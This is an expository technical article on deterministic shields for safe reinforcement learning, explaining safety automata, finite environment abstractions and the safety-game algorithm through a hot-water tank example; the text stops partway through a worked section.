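# Deterministic shields for reinforcement learning, built from finite abstractions of the environment

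## Reinforcement learning, safety rules and the job of a shield

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and over many rounds the agent shifts towards the actions that earn more in the long run. A *deterministic shield* is a finite-state machine placed between the agent and its environment. It blocks or replaces any action that would make it impossible to guarantee a stated safety rule. Designers compute the shield before learning starts, using the rule and a coarse, worst-case description of the environment, and it works during and after training.

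A reinforcement learning agent finds out what an action does by taking it, so it may take harmful actions during training. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as one reason why reinforcement learning on its own offers no safety guarantee. They add that an agent may still pick a harmful action after it has stopped exploring and settled on the best actions it knows.

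### What the learner computes

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, s_I, A, P, R)$, where $S$ is a finite set of states, $s_I$ the initial state, $A$ a finite set of actions, $P$ the transition probabilities and $R$ the reward function. At step $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ and gives the agent the reward $r_{t+1} = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

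A policy $\pi: S \to A$ assigns an action to every state. The agent looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of the discounted return

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r_{t+1}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1,$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that comes ten steps later has about 35% of its weight.

Q-learning is the simplest widely used way to find such a policy. The agent keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of state and action, its running estimate of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on. After taking $a$ in $s$, receiving $r$ and arriving in $s'$, it adjusts that one entry:

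$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\bigr].$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the true values with probability 1. Their theorem requires bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often, including actions that wreck the machine.

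The obvious remedy, a penalty for harmful actions, teaches the agent only through accidents. Suppose a harmful action gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode, its table entry starts at 0, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The first accident lowers the entry to −10 and the second to −19, and it takes seven to bring it below −50. These accidents change the entry for only one action in one state. The same action in the neighbouring state has its own entry, which is still 0. A neural network in place of the table can generalise to similar states, but it still learns from accidents.

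Even a perfectly trained agent will break a safety rule when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra point but ends in a crash once in 200 attempts. With a penalty of 100, crashes subtract half a point per attempt on average, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. A penalty of 1,000 would make this shortcut a net loss, but some rarer accident will then be worth the risk. Raising the penalty can also interfere with learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a robot to visit regions of a small grid in a set order, and an unshielded learner with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the reward that the other learners did. They also trained a simulated car with a penalty for each crash into a wall, and it was still crashing when the simulation ended. The drone that Könighofer and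 colleagues trained without a shield settled on the shortest and narrowest route between buildings, although collisions reduced its reward.

### A water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate their method with a hot-water storage tank, which will serve as the running example here. The tank holds 100 litres, and water leaves it at a rate that varies between 0 and 1 litre per second. The agent controls only the inflow valve, which it sets once a second. The valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and nothing when closed. To limit wear, the agent must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The tank must never run dry or overflow.

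A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the filling level in an unknown way. The agent has to learn which levels take little energy to maintain, and a rule must hold while it learns.

Each second, the level rises by between 0 and 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by between 0 and 1 litre if it is closed. Suppose the tank holds 97 litres and the agent opens the valve. After one second the level is at most 99, so a check that looked only one second ahead would allow the action. After two seconds the level may be 101, and the wear rule forbids closing the valve until the third second is over. A shield therefore has to block the action at 97 litres, before anything has gone wrong, and to do that it has to account for every way the level could change afterwards.

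### Safety, liveness and a notation for both

"The tank must never overflow" belongs to a class of rules with a precise definition. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution of a system as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property $P$ is a *safety property* if every execution $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

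$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_{<i}\,\beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_{<i}$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$ and $\beta$ ranges over all infinite sequences. Once the tank has overflowed, no later good conduct undoes it. A *liveness property* is one that no finite beginning can rule out: for every finite sequence $\alpha$ there is a continuation $\beta$ with $\alpha\beta \in P$. "The tank is at some point more than half full" is a liveness property, since a tank that has stayed low for a year may still fill up tomorrow. With a deadline it changes class. "More than half full within ten minutes" is a safety property, because at the end of the tenth minute the breach is there for anyone to see.

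Shields are mainly for safety properties, because every violation of a safety property happens at a particular moment, so there is an earlier action to block. Violations of liveness properties have no such moment. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (Wen, Ehlers and Topcu, 2015) gives a two-state example in which the agent earns 10 points for each step it spends in the first state and nothing in the second, but must eventually move to the second. Waiting one more step before moving always earns more, yet never moving breaks the rule. No single step of waiting breaks it, so a shield has no action to block.

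A shield can still help with a requirement that isn't purely a safety property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a shield can enforce the safety part and leave the rest to the learner. Könighofer and colleagues mention a drone that must eventually reach its destination. A shield can stop it from draining its battery on the way, which keeps arrival possible but doesn't ensure it.

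Engineers usually write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" ($\land$), "or", "not" and "if … then" ($\to$). A formula is true or false of an infinite sequence of steps, read from a given step onwards. Three operators are enough here:

- $\mathsf{G}$, "globally": $\mathsf{G}(level > 0)$ holds if the level is above zero at this step and at every later one.
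- $\mathsf{X}$, "next": $\mathsf{X}\,open$ holds if the valve is open at the next step.
- $\mathsf{F}$, "eventually": $\mathsf{F}(level > 50)$ holds if the level exceeds 50 litres at this step or at some later one.

Wen and colleagues write $\square$, $\bigcirc$ and $\lozenge$ for the same operators. The complete rule for the tank, with one step per second, is

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathsf{G}(level > 0)\\
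\land\;&\mathsf{G}(level < 100)\\
\land\;&\mathsf{G}\bigl((open \land \mathsf{X}\,close) \to (\mathsf{XX}\,close \land \mathsf{XXX}\,close)\bigr)\\
\land\;&\mathsf{G}\bigl((close \land \mathsf{X}\,open) \to (\mathsf{XX}\,open \land \mathsf{XXX}\,open)\bigr).
\end{aligned}
$$

In words: the level always stays above zero, and it always stays below 100 litres. Whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it remains closed for the two steps after that, which makes three closed seconds in all. Whenever it is closed at one step and open at the next, it likewise remains open for two more. (Taken literally, a tank with exactly 100 litres in it already breaks the rule. And the setting at the very start is exempt from the three-second minimum, because no switch precedes it.)

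The valve conditions concern the agent's own actions, and a machine that stores the last few settings can enforce them without a model of the water. The agent influences the water level only indirectly, so to enforce the level conditions, the shield needs a description of how the level can change. An *abstraction* will provide this description. It is a finite automaton that accepts everything the real tank can do and possibly more. The formula does not include energy, which is handled by the reward.

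### What "deterministic" promises

In the phrase "deterministic shield", "deterministic" describes the guarantee that no violation occurs in any behaviour the abstraction allows, however improbable. The environment and the agent can still be random. For example, the tank's outflow can fluctuate by chance, and the agent can explore by choosing actions at random. The computation of the shield uses only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

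Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this step with a drone. In the MDP, the action "north" in a certain cell takes the drone north with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ the wind carries it diagonally into a building. For the deterministic view, they drop the probabilities and let an opponent choose between the two outcomes. The action then counts as unsafe whether $1-p$ is one half or one in a million. They concede that this can be overly conservative, and that an absolute guarantee may not be available where sensors or other aircraft could misbehave at any time.

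A *probabilistic shield* is the alternative for such cases. It blocks an action only if even the safest choice of later actions would leave a risk above a threshold $\varepsilon$ of reaching an unsafe state within $h$ steps. The step limit is needed because an event with a small fixed chance at every step becomes certain over an infinite run. When Könighofer and colleagues gave the wind a 5% chance of displacing the drone, a shield with $\varepsilon = 0$ made it take the long way round a building, while shields with $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and $0.05$ let it fly between the buildings and earn more reward.

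The risks that a threshold allows add up over repeated actions. In another of their examples, one action leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and the other is harmless, and the aim is to keep the total risk over four steps at or below 0.1. A shield that judges each action by the best possible future permits the risky action every time, since the agent could choose the harmless one from then on. An agent that takes the risky action all four times fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, about 34%. Risk doesn't accumulate under an absolute guarantee, because every permitted action has zero risk. Like a probabilistic guarantee, though, an absolute one is only as good as the description of the environment it relies on.

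### Where the idea came from

The idea of blocking the actions of a controller that isn't fully trusted is older than modern reinforcement learning. In 1987, Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* studied a process that produces a sequence of events and a supervisor that can forbid only some of them. It reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to a search for the largest controllable set of legal event sequences. A set is controllable, roughly, if no event that the supervisor can't forbid leads out of it. In the tank example, the supervisor can forbid a valve setting but not a fall in the level. Shielding keeps the requirement that the set be as large as possible in the form of *minimal interference*, which means that a shield may block an action only if the abstraction leaves no way to guarantee safety after it.

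The word "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues wanted to guarantee a few critical properties of circuits too complex to verify as a whole. Their example is a traffic-light controller at a crossing of a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must briefly have red before green switches from one road to the other. A shield that always showed red on both roads would satisfy these rules but be useless, so Bloem and colleagues also required the shield to correct the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. They needed no model of the traffic because their rules restrict the lights themselves. A shield for the tank does need a model of how the level changes, because if the level could jump anywhere within a second,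 no valve setting would be safe.

Two groups meanwhile added learning. Wen and colleagues first computed a permissive strategy, which offers the agent several actions in each situation, all compatible with keeping the rule against a hostile environment. A learner then searched among these for the best worst-case reward. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, took a similar approach to a random environment. In their motivating scenario, a robot must avoid a janitor who wanders at random, and it knows all the probabilities but not the penalty for each movement. The problem was harder because their safety bound is a probability. In one small example with a bound of 0.3, two choices are each acceptable alone but together raise the risk to 0.36, so no list of allowed actions per state can include every safe policy and exclude every unsafe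 one. They had to compute one safe set of policies at a time, learn inside it, exclude the result and start again. Absolute safety avoids this problem because an action that leaves the agent able to keep the rule forever stays acceptable whatever the agent chooses elsewhere, as long as it keeps choosing acceptable actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues combined these ideas in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, a 2017 preprint published at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018. Their shield either gives the learner a list of allowed actions or checks the action it has chosen. They mainly changed how much work it takes to build a shield. By their account, this depends on the complexity of the rule and on a very abstract version of the system, which leaves out parts of the state that don't affect safety. The earlier learning methods had used the full model, and Wen's, as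 they point out, could not be combined with function approximation such as neural networks. In one experiment, a deep network learned the submarine game *Seaquest* from raw screen images, while the shield used only the depth, the oxygen reserve and the number of divers on board. Similarly, one could add the water temperature or the hourly price of electricity to the tank learner's state without adding anything to its shield.

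Somebody still has to write the coarse model. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of their approach and argue that it is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment. The tank example supports their argument, since nobody could tell that opening the valve at 97 litres is a mistake without knowing that the inflow may reach 2 litres per second.

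## The safety automaton and the finite abstraction

An algorithm needs the safety rule and the possible behaviour of the environment in the same finite form to decide whether an action is safe. Alshiekh and colleagues write both as automata that read one label-action pair per step. One automaton rejects sequences that break the rule, and the other rejects sequences that the environment cannot produce.

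### What the shield observes

An *observer function* $f: S \to L$ gives every state of the MDP a *label* from a finite set $L$. The shield reads only the label of a state. For the tank, let $f$ round the water level down to whole litres, so that $L = \{0, 1, \dots, 100\}$. Label 50 stands for every state with at least 50 but less than 51 litres, whatever the water temperature, and label 100 for a full tank.

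Other shielding papers use the same kind of function under different names. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022) uses a function $Z$ from states to safety-relevant observations. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a map $\alpha$ from a possibly infinite set of states to a finite one.

Rounding makes the rule the shield enforces slightly stricter than the formula. Label 0 covers both an empty tank and a tank with half a litre in it, and since the shield can't distinguish them, it has to treat both as a breach.

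### The rule as an automaton

A *safety automaton* is a tuple $(Q, q_0, \Sigma, \delta, F)$, where $Q$ is a finite set of states, $q_0$ the initial state, $\Sigma = L \times A$ the set of possible inputs, $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$ the transition function and $F \subseteq Q$ the set of safe states. An input sequence $(l_0,a_0)(l_1,a_1)\dots$ produces the run

$$q_{i+1} = \delta\bigl(q_i, (l_i, a_i)\bigr), \qquad i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

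and the sequence satisfies the rule if every $q_i$ is in $F$. The automaton is deterministic in the sense that each sequence has exactly one run. (This is a different use of the word from "deterministic shield", where it describes the guarantee.)

A run that leaves $F$ does so after finitely many steps, as the definition of a safety property requires. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) also requires that no transition lead from outside $F$ back into it. Alshiekh and colleagues omit this condition, but the same sequences pass either way, because a run fails if it leaves $F$ even once. Designers rarely draw these automata by hand, since known algorithms translate an LTL safety formula into one.

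The tank's automaton has six safe states and an error state. It counts how long the valve has kept its present setting:

| State | Valve so far | Next state if the agent chooses *open* | Next state if the agent chooses *close* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_a$ | closed for 3 steps or more | $q_b$ | $q_a$ |
| $q_b$ | open for 1 step | $q_c$ | error |
| $q_c$ | open for 2 steps | $q_d$ | error |
| $q_d$ | open for 3 steps or more | $q_d$ | $q_e$ |
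| $q_e$ | closed for 1 step | error | $q_f$ |
| $q_f$ | closed for 2 steps | error | $q_a$ |

These transitions apply when the label is from 1 to 99. On label 0 or 100, the automaton moves from any state to the error state and never leaves it.

Suppose the run starts in $q_a$, with the valve closed for some time already. The input $(50, open)$ leads to $q_b$ and $(52, open)$ to $q_c$. If the next input is $(53, close)$, the automaton enters the error state, because the valve has been open for only two seconds. Had the agent waited one more second, closing would have led from $q_d$ to $q_e$. (Starting in $q_a$ is a little stricter than the formula, which exempts the very first setting from the three-second minimum.)

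The number of states depends on what the rule requires the automaton to store. If each setting must be held for at least $n$ seconds, the automaton needs $2n$ safe states, so a ten-minute minimum would need 1,200. The water level adds no states, because the automaton checks only the current label and does not store it. The automaton drawn by Alshiekh and colleagues reads only three bands: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99. With the level in whole litres, these are 0, 1 to 99, and 100.

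### What counts as an abstraction

The second automaton describes the environment. Call a sequence $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \dots$ a trace of the MDP $\mathcal{M}$ if it starts in the initial state and every step is possible, that is, $P(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}) > 0$ for all $i$. An *abstraction* of $\mathcal{M}$ under the observer function $f$ is a safety automaton

$$\varphi^{\mathcal{M}} = (Q_{\mathcal{M}}, q_{0,\mathcal{M}}, L \times A, \delta_{\mathcal{M}}, F_{\mathcal{M}})$$

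whose run on $(f(s_0),a_0)(f(s_1),a_1)\dots$ stays in $F_{\mathcal{M}}$ for every trace of $\mathcal{M}$. With $\mathcal{L}(\varphi^{\mathcal{M}})$ for the set of sequences the automaton accepts, the condition reads

$$\bigl\{(f(s_0),a_0)(f(s_1),a_1)\dots \;\big|\; s_0a_0s_1a_1\dots \text{ is a trace of } \mathcal{M}\bigr\} \;\subseteq\; \mathcal{L}(\varphi^{\mathcal{M}}).$$

The *covering condition* requires the automaton to accept every sequence that the environment can produce. The automaton may also accept other sequences, so it over-approximates the environment. If the agent can keep the rule on every sequence that the automaton accepts, it can therefore keep the rule on every real one.

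The condition applies to every sequence of actions, including foolish ones. A logbook from a careful operator who never opened the valve when the tank held more than 80 litres contains only real traces, but it gives no evidence about what happens if the valve is opened at 97 litres, and a shield needs that information. Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that $F_{\mathcal{M}}$ contains no dead ends, meaning states from which every continuation eventually leaves $F_{\mathcal{M}}$. Removing dead ends doesn't affect the real traces, and it makes the automaton reject an impossible sequence as early as it can.

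Probabilities drop out because the definition asks only whether $P$ is positive. Waga and colleagues use a version of the tank in whole litres, in which the inflow through an open valve is 1 or 2 and the outflow 0 or 1, all four combinations being equally likely. In each second with the valve open, the level stays the same with probability 1/4, rises by 1 with probability 1/2 and rises by 2 with probability 1/4. Any other positive probabilities would give the same set of traces. (Where the level can be any real number, a single exact outcome usually has probability zero, and "possible" means that it lies within the stated range.)

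Waga and colleagues start with a game in which an opponent picks the inflow and outflow after each valve setting, then obtain an MDP by fixing the probabilities of the opponent's choices. Each choice of probabilities gives a different MDP, and the game covers them all. The same bounds also cover an outflow that depends on its own past, such as that of a household that draws water in bursts, which an MDP over the water level can't represent. One reason Könighofer and colleagues give for taking the worst-case view is that there may not be enough data to estimate probabilities.

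A finite automaton can also cover an MDP with infinitely many states, because it only has to accept the sequences of labels the states produce, not reproduce the states themselves, and there are finitely many labels. The designer doesn't have to know the transition function either. A valid bound on the outflow is enough, even if nobody knows what makes the outflow vary within that bound.

### The tank's abstraction

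For the tank, interval arithmetic gives the abstraction. Label $k$ means that the true level $x$ satisfies $k \le x < k+1$. With the valve open, the level one second later lies between $x$ and $x+2$, so it is at least $k$ and below $k+3$. With the valve closed, it lies between $x-1$ and $x$. The possible next labels are therefore

$$N(k, open) = \{k,\; k+1,\; k+2\}, \qquad N(k, close) = \{k-1,\; k\},$$

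with 0 in place of anything below 0 and 100 in place of anything above 100.

Each state of the automaton is a pair $(k, v)$ of the last label and the last valve setting. When the next input is $(l, a)$, the automaton moves to $(l, a)$ if $l \in N(k, v)$, and to an error state otherwise. If it starts in $(50, close)$, for a tank about half full, it accepts $(50, open)(52, close)(51, close)$ but rejects any sequence that begins with $(50, open)(53, close)$, because no tank of this kind gains 3 litres between two such readings. Unlike the error state in the rule's automaton, this one shows that the description of the tank was wrong, and the agent may have done nothing wrong.

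Alshiekh and colleagues draw a smaller automaton with 100 states, one for each one-litre band from 0 to 100, plus an error state. Their drawing pairs an action with the level it leads to, whereas their formal definition pairs a level with the action taken next. Under the definition, the automaton has to store the valve setting until the next label arrives, so the states above are pairs. This needs no extra storage when the two automata run side by side, because the rule's automaton already stores the setting: the valve is open in $q_b$, $q_c$ and $q_d$ and closed in the other three states.

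Their drawing also has no state for a full tank. The version above needs one because an unshielded agent can fill the tank, and the covering condition applies to that trace too. Without label 100, the automaton would classify an overflow as impossible, so a shield would not have to prevent it.

### Simulators, MDPs and other models

An abstraction is easy to confuse with a simulator, since both describe what the environment might do next. A simulator returns one possible outcome per call, but an abstraction must include all of them, and no number of calls proves that an outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues make this point about the standard Clopper–Pearson confidence interval. If an outcome occurs in none of $N$ samples, the interval still reaches up to a probability of

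$$1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N},$$

where $\tau$ is the accepted chance of error. For $\tau = 0.05$ and $N = 20{,}000$, the largest number of samples they took per state and action, this is about 1 in 5,400. A common way out is to assume that every possible transition has at least some known minimum probability. Enough samples can then rule out a missing transition with high confidence. That suits their probabilistic shields, but an absolute guarantee needs more than high confidence.

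If a program defines the environment completely, software can derive the model from that program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates a model of a simulated grid world with a single command. A second program computes the shield from this model, and the agent then trains in the original simulation, so the model and the simulator are separate objects even in this case. No such command exists for a physical system such as a hot-water tank.

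The MDP contains more information than the abstraction, including probabilities and rewards, so in principle one could compute the best policy from it. The tank's abstraction contains nothing about energy, so one could not use it to find the water level with the lowest energy use.

Planners sometimes shrink a model by merging states with equal rewards, but this can discard information a shield needs. Suppose that keeping the water warm costs the same at 50 litres as at 97, so the two levels have equal rewards. Opening the valve is safe only at 50, so the observer function keeps the levels separate. It does merge two states that both have 50 litres but different electricity prices, even though their rewards differ.

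### Leaving features out

Könighofer and colleagues give the temperature and the drone's destination as examples of features that a model for collision avoidance can omit. The learner needs the destination because its reward depends on arriving there, but the shield needs only what affects collisions, such as the drone's position, the buildings and the wind. The same shield therefore works for every delivery address, provided that the buildings and the wind still match the model.

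The abstraction can be much smaller than the MDP because each added feature multiplies the number of states in the MDP. If the tank's MDP distinguished 101 levels, 60 temperatures and 24 hourly electricity prices, it would have 145,440 states, while the abstraction would not change.

A designer can leave out a feature that affects safety if the abstraction allows for all its values. Suppose the inflow through an open valve is always exactly 1 litre per second by day but can reach 2 litres per second at night, when the water pressure is high. The abstraction above ignores the time of day but is still valid, because it allows for the night's inflow at every hour. The loss of precision makes the shield more cautious than necessary by day, which a designer could fix by adding the hour to the label. Leaving out the hour and using the daytime inflow throughout would be an error, because at night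 the level can rise from 50 litres to 52 in a second, while the model would allow only label 50 or 51 after label 50.

### Too coarse, or wrong

Any one-state automaton that accepts every sequence satisfies the covering condition, and it is even enough for the valve-wear rule. It is useless for the water-level rule, as is an abstraction built on the three bands that the water-level rule distinguishes.

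Suppose the abstraction uses only the labels "dry", "in between" and "full". A tank with 1.5 litres can fall to half a litre within a second of the valve closing, so the automaton must allow "dry" to follow "in between". But it has the same state for 1.5 litres as for 50, so in effect it allows the level to drop from 50 to 0 in a second. Similarly, it allows a jump from 50 to 100 when the valve is open. The next step may therefore break the rule whichever setting the agent chooses. Although the automaton covers everything the real tank does, the agent has no winning strategy, and a shield built from this automaton would have no action to permit.

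A more elaborate automaton over the same three labels wouldn't help. As long as the tank neither overflows nor runs dry, the label is "in between" every second, so any fixed strategy based on the labels produces one fixed sequence of valve settings. If that sequence opens the valve infinitely often, the tank may gain 2 litres in every open second and lose nothing in the closed ones until it overflows. If the sequence eventually keeps the valve closed, the tank may lose a litre every second until it is dry. Planning ahead therefore requires finer bands than the three needed to state the rule.

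The following limits for labels of different widths come from counting three seconds ahead in the worst case. The lowest band always counts as dry because it includes an empty tank.

| Width of a band | Agent may switch from closed to open | Agent may switch from open to closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | below 94 litres | from 4 litres |
| 5 litres | below 85 litres | from 20 litres |
| 20 litres | below 40 litres | from 80 litres |
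| 25 litres | never | never |

With one-litre bands, any sequence of labels the abstraction accepts could come from a real tank whose level changes by whole litres. With five-litre bands, the abstraction allows the level in a closed tank to fall a whole band each second, which is 15 litres in three seconds, while the real level would fall at most 3. With 20-litre bands, the agent can still keep the rule, but only by making the level swing between nearly full and less than half full. If the cheapest level to maintain is 60 litres, the agent can never learn to stay there. With 25-litre bands, it can't keep the rule at all.

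If one abstraction allows everything that another allows and more, a shield built from the larger one is just as safe but may block more actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues find the same asymmetry for probabilistic shields. Their safety theorem holds for any finite safety abstraction, while their theorem on rewards also requires each sequence of abstract states and actions to correspond to only one real sequence. In their experiments with a variant of the game *Pacman*, small samples gave such wide ranges for the transition probabilities that no shield could meet the required safety level. Finer labels make an abstraction more precise, but they also mean more states and a larger game to solve.

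An abstraction can also fail by being wrong about the environment. Suppose a designer believes that the outflow never exceeds half a litre per second, when it can reach 1. With one-litre labels, the mistake happens to do no harm. A level of 50.2 can still fall to 49.7, so the automaton must allow a drop from label 50 to 49, and interval arithmetic produces the same transitions as before. With half-litre labels, the same belief allows a closed tank to fall by at most one label per second. A real tank can fall by two, from 50 litres to 49, and that one trace violates the covering condition.

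A shield built from the half-litre version would let the agent close the valve at 2 litres, because in the model at least half a litre remains after three seconds. The real tank could be dry after two seconds, while the wear rule still keeps the valve closed. The proof of safety would be sound for the modelled tank but would not apply to the real one. Neither error is visible in the automaton, which is well formed in both cases. A solver will report that the three-band model leaves no winning strategy, but detecting that the outflow figure is too low requires knowledge of the tank.

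## The product game and its winning region

The two automata show whether the agent has kept the rule and whether the tank has behaved as described. Alshiekh and colleagues combine them into a two-player game to decide what the agent may do next. The agent chooses the actions and an opponent chooses the labels. A standard algorithm then finds the states from which the agent can keep the rule forever, whatever the opponent does within the abstraction.

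### Two automata, one game

A state of the *product game* is a pair $(q, q_{\mathcal{M}})$, with $q$ from the rule's automaton and $q_{\mathcal{M}}$ from the abstraction. The set of game states is therefore $G = Q \times Q_{\mathcal{M}}$, and play starts in $(q_0, q_{0,\mathcal{M}})$. Each round has two moves. The environment picks a label $l$, and the agent, having seen it, picks an action $a$. Both automata then read the input $(l,a)$:

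$$\delta^g\bigl((q, q_{\mathcal{M}}),\, l,\, a\bigr) = \bigl(\delta(q,(l,a)),\; \delta_{\mathcal{M}}(q_{\mathcal{M}},(l,a))\bigr).$$

In the tank's game, a play might start in $(q_a, (50, close))$, with the valve closed for some time and a last reading of 50 litres. Suppose the environment picks label 49 and the agent opens the valve, which leads to $(q_b, (49, open))$. The environment then picks 51, and the agent closes the valve again. The abstraction moves to $(51, close)$, but the agent loses because the valve has been open for only one second, which sends the rule's automaton to its error state.

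The agent wins a play if every state in it belongs to the safe set

$$F^g = (F \times Q_{\mathcal{M}}) \;\cup\; \bigl(Q \times (Q_{\mathcal{M}} \setminus F_{\mathcal{M}})\bigr).$$

The first set contains the states in which the rule's automaton is still in a safe state. The second set contains the states in which the abstraction has reached its error state, whether or not the rule has been broken. The agent therefore loses only by entering $(Q \setminus F) \times F_{\mathcal{M}}$, where the rule has been broken even though the environment has behaved as the abstraction describes.

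### Why an impossible reading counts as a win

The abstraction would have no effect without the second half of the safe set. The environment may pick any of the 101 labels, including those that no real tank could produce. With the valve closed and a last reading of 50, it may pick 0, which sends the rule's automaton to its error state. If the safe set were only $F \times Q_{\mathcal{M}}$, the agent would lose this play, and the environment could win from every other state in the same way. With the second half included, the agent wins because the jump from 50 to 0 also sends the abstraction to its error state.

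Alshiekh and colleagues merge all these states into a single *paradise state*, from which the agent always wins. The merger is harmless for the tank because its abstraction never leaves the error state. Forbidding the environment to pick impossible labels would work equally well. In the drone game that Könighofer and colleagues draw, for example, the environment chooses only among the outcomes in the graph, so the game needs no paradise state.

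A play that visits an unsafe state is lost, even if an impossible label later leads to the paradise state. In real operation, the agent also can't reach the paradise state by choosing an unusual action, because the covering condition makes the abstraction accept every action after every sequence that the real environment can produce. Only an impossible label leads out of the abstraction.

The ban on dead ends in the abstraction can also affect who wins the game. Suppose an abstraction accepted a jump from 50 litres to 0 and rejected the sequence only one step later. The jump would break the rule while the abstraction was still in a safe state, so the agent would lose because of a sequence that no tank can produce. Once the designer removes the dead end, the jump itself leads to the paradise state.

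In their university lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan call it a "debatable choice" to count states reached by impossible readings as safe. The choice is hard to dispute when solving the game, because if a reading that the abstraction rules out counted as a loss, the environment could win at once by producing one. It is debatable what a shield should do if a real reading leads to one of these states, because the abstraction is then wrong but the game still treats every further action as safe.

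### Removing the lost states

A strategy for the agent assigns an action to each pair of game state and label. The *winning region* $W$ is the set of game states from which some strategy wins against every sequence of labels. To compute it, define for any set $X$ of game states

$$\mathrm{CPre}(X) = \{\, g \in G \mid \forall l \in L\;\, \exists a \in A:\; \delta^g(g,l,a) \in X \,\}.$$

These are the states from which the agent can make sure that the next state is in $X$, whichever label comes. The algorithm starts from the safe set and repeatedly removes every state in which some label leaves the agent no action back into the set:

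$$W_0 = F^g, \qquad W_{i+1} = W_i \cap \mathrm{CPre}(W_i).$$

It stops when a pass removes nothing. Every earlier pass removes at least one state, and there are finitely many, so it always stops.

Alechina and Logan give an example with three states, of which 0 and 1 are safe and 2 is not. In state 1, the environment can force a move to state 2 whether the agent chooses "stay" or "go", so the first pass removes state 1 even though it is safe. The agent can stay in state 0, so the second pass removes nothing and the winning region is $\{0\}$.

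Two arguments show that the final set is the winning region. First, the agent wins from every state in it. Since the last pass removed nothing, every state in the set has at least one action for each label that leads back into the set. An agent that always takes such an action stays in the set forever, and the set contains only safe states. The agent needs no memory beyond the current game state and label.

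Secondly, the algorithm never removes a state that the agent could have won from. Take any set $X$ of safe states in which each state and label leaves an action back into $X$, so that $X \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(X)$. At the start, $X \subseteq W_0$. If $X \subseteq W_i$, then

$$X \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(X) \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(W_i),$$

because a larger target is never harder to reach, and so $X \subseteq W_{i+1}$. Every such $X$ therefore survives all the passes, which makes the final set the largest of its kind. The states from which the agent can win form such a set, because a winning strategy only ever leads to states from which it still wins.

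The environment can force the play from a state removed in pass $i$ to an unsafe state within $i$ rounds. In each round, it picks a label for which every action leads to a state that was removed in an earlier pass or unsafe from the start. Every state is therefore either winning for the agent or lost within a known number of rounds.

Many papers describe the same computation as growing the set of lost states. They call the result an *attractor*, the set of states from which a player can force the play into a given target. In *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014), the winning states are all states outside the attractor of the unsafe ones. *Games on Graphs* (2024) proves that the attractor is complete after at most as many stages as there are states, and that the other player wins from every state outside it.

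Scanning the whole graph on every pass could take time quadratic in its size. The usual remedy is to keep, for each pair of game state and label, a counter of the actions that still lead into the set. When the algorithm removes a state, it looks up the transitions that lead to it and lowers their counters by one. If a counter reaches zero, its state is lost as well. The algorithm removes each state at most once, so it handles each transition at most once, and the total time is proportional to $|G| \cdot |L| \cdot |A|$, the number of transitions. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) sets up a counter only when the first successor of its state joins the attractor, which avoids any work on transitions that never lead to a lost state.

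Solving the game takes time linear in its size, but the game can be huge. Alechina and Logan point out that the automaton for an LTL safety formula can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and its size multiplies that of the abstraction. The automaton for the tank formula is small, with six safe states.

### The tank, solved by hand

In whole litres, the tank loses at most 1 litre per second when the valve is closed and gains at most 2 when it is open. Readings from 1 to 99 are safe. The calculation is easiest to follow from the point where the agent has read the level and must choose a valve setting.

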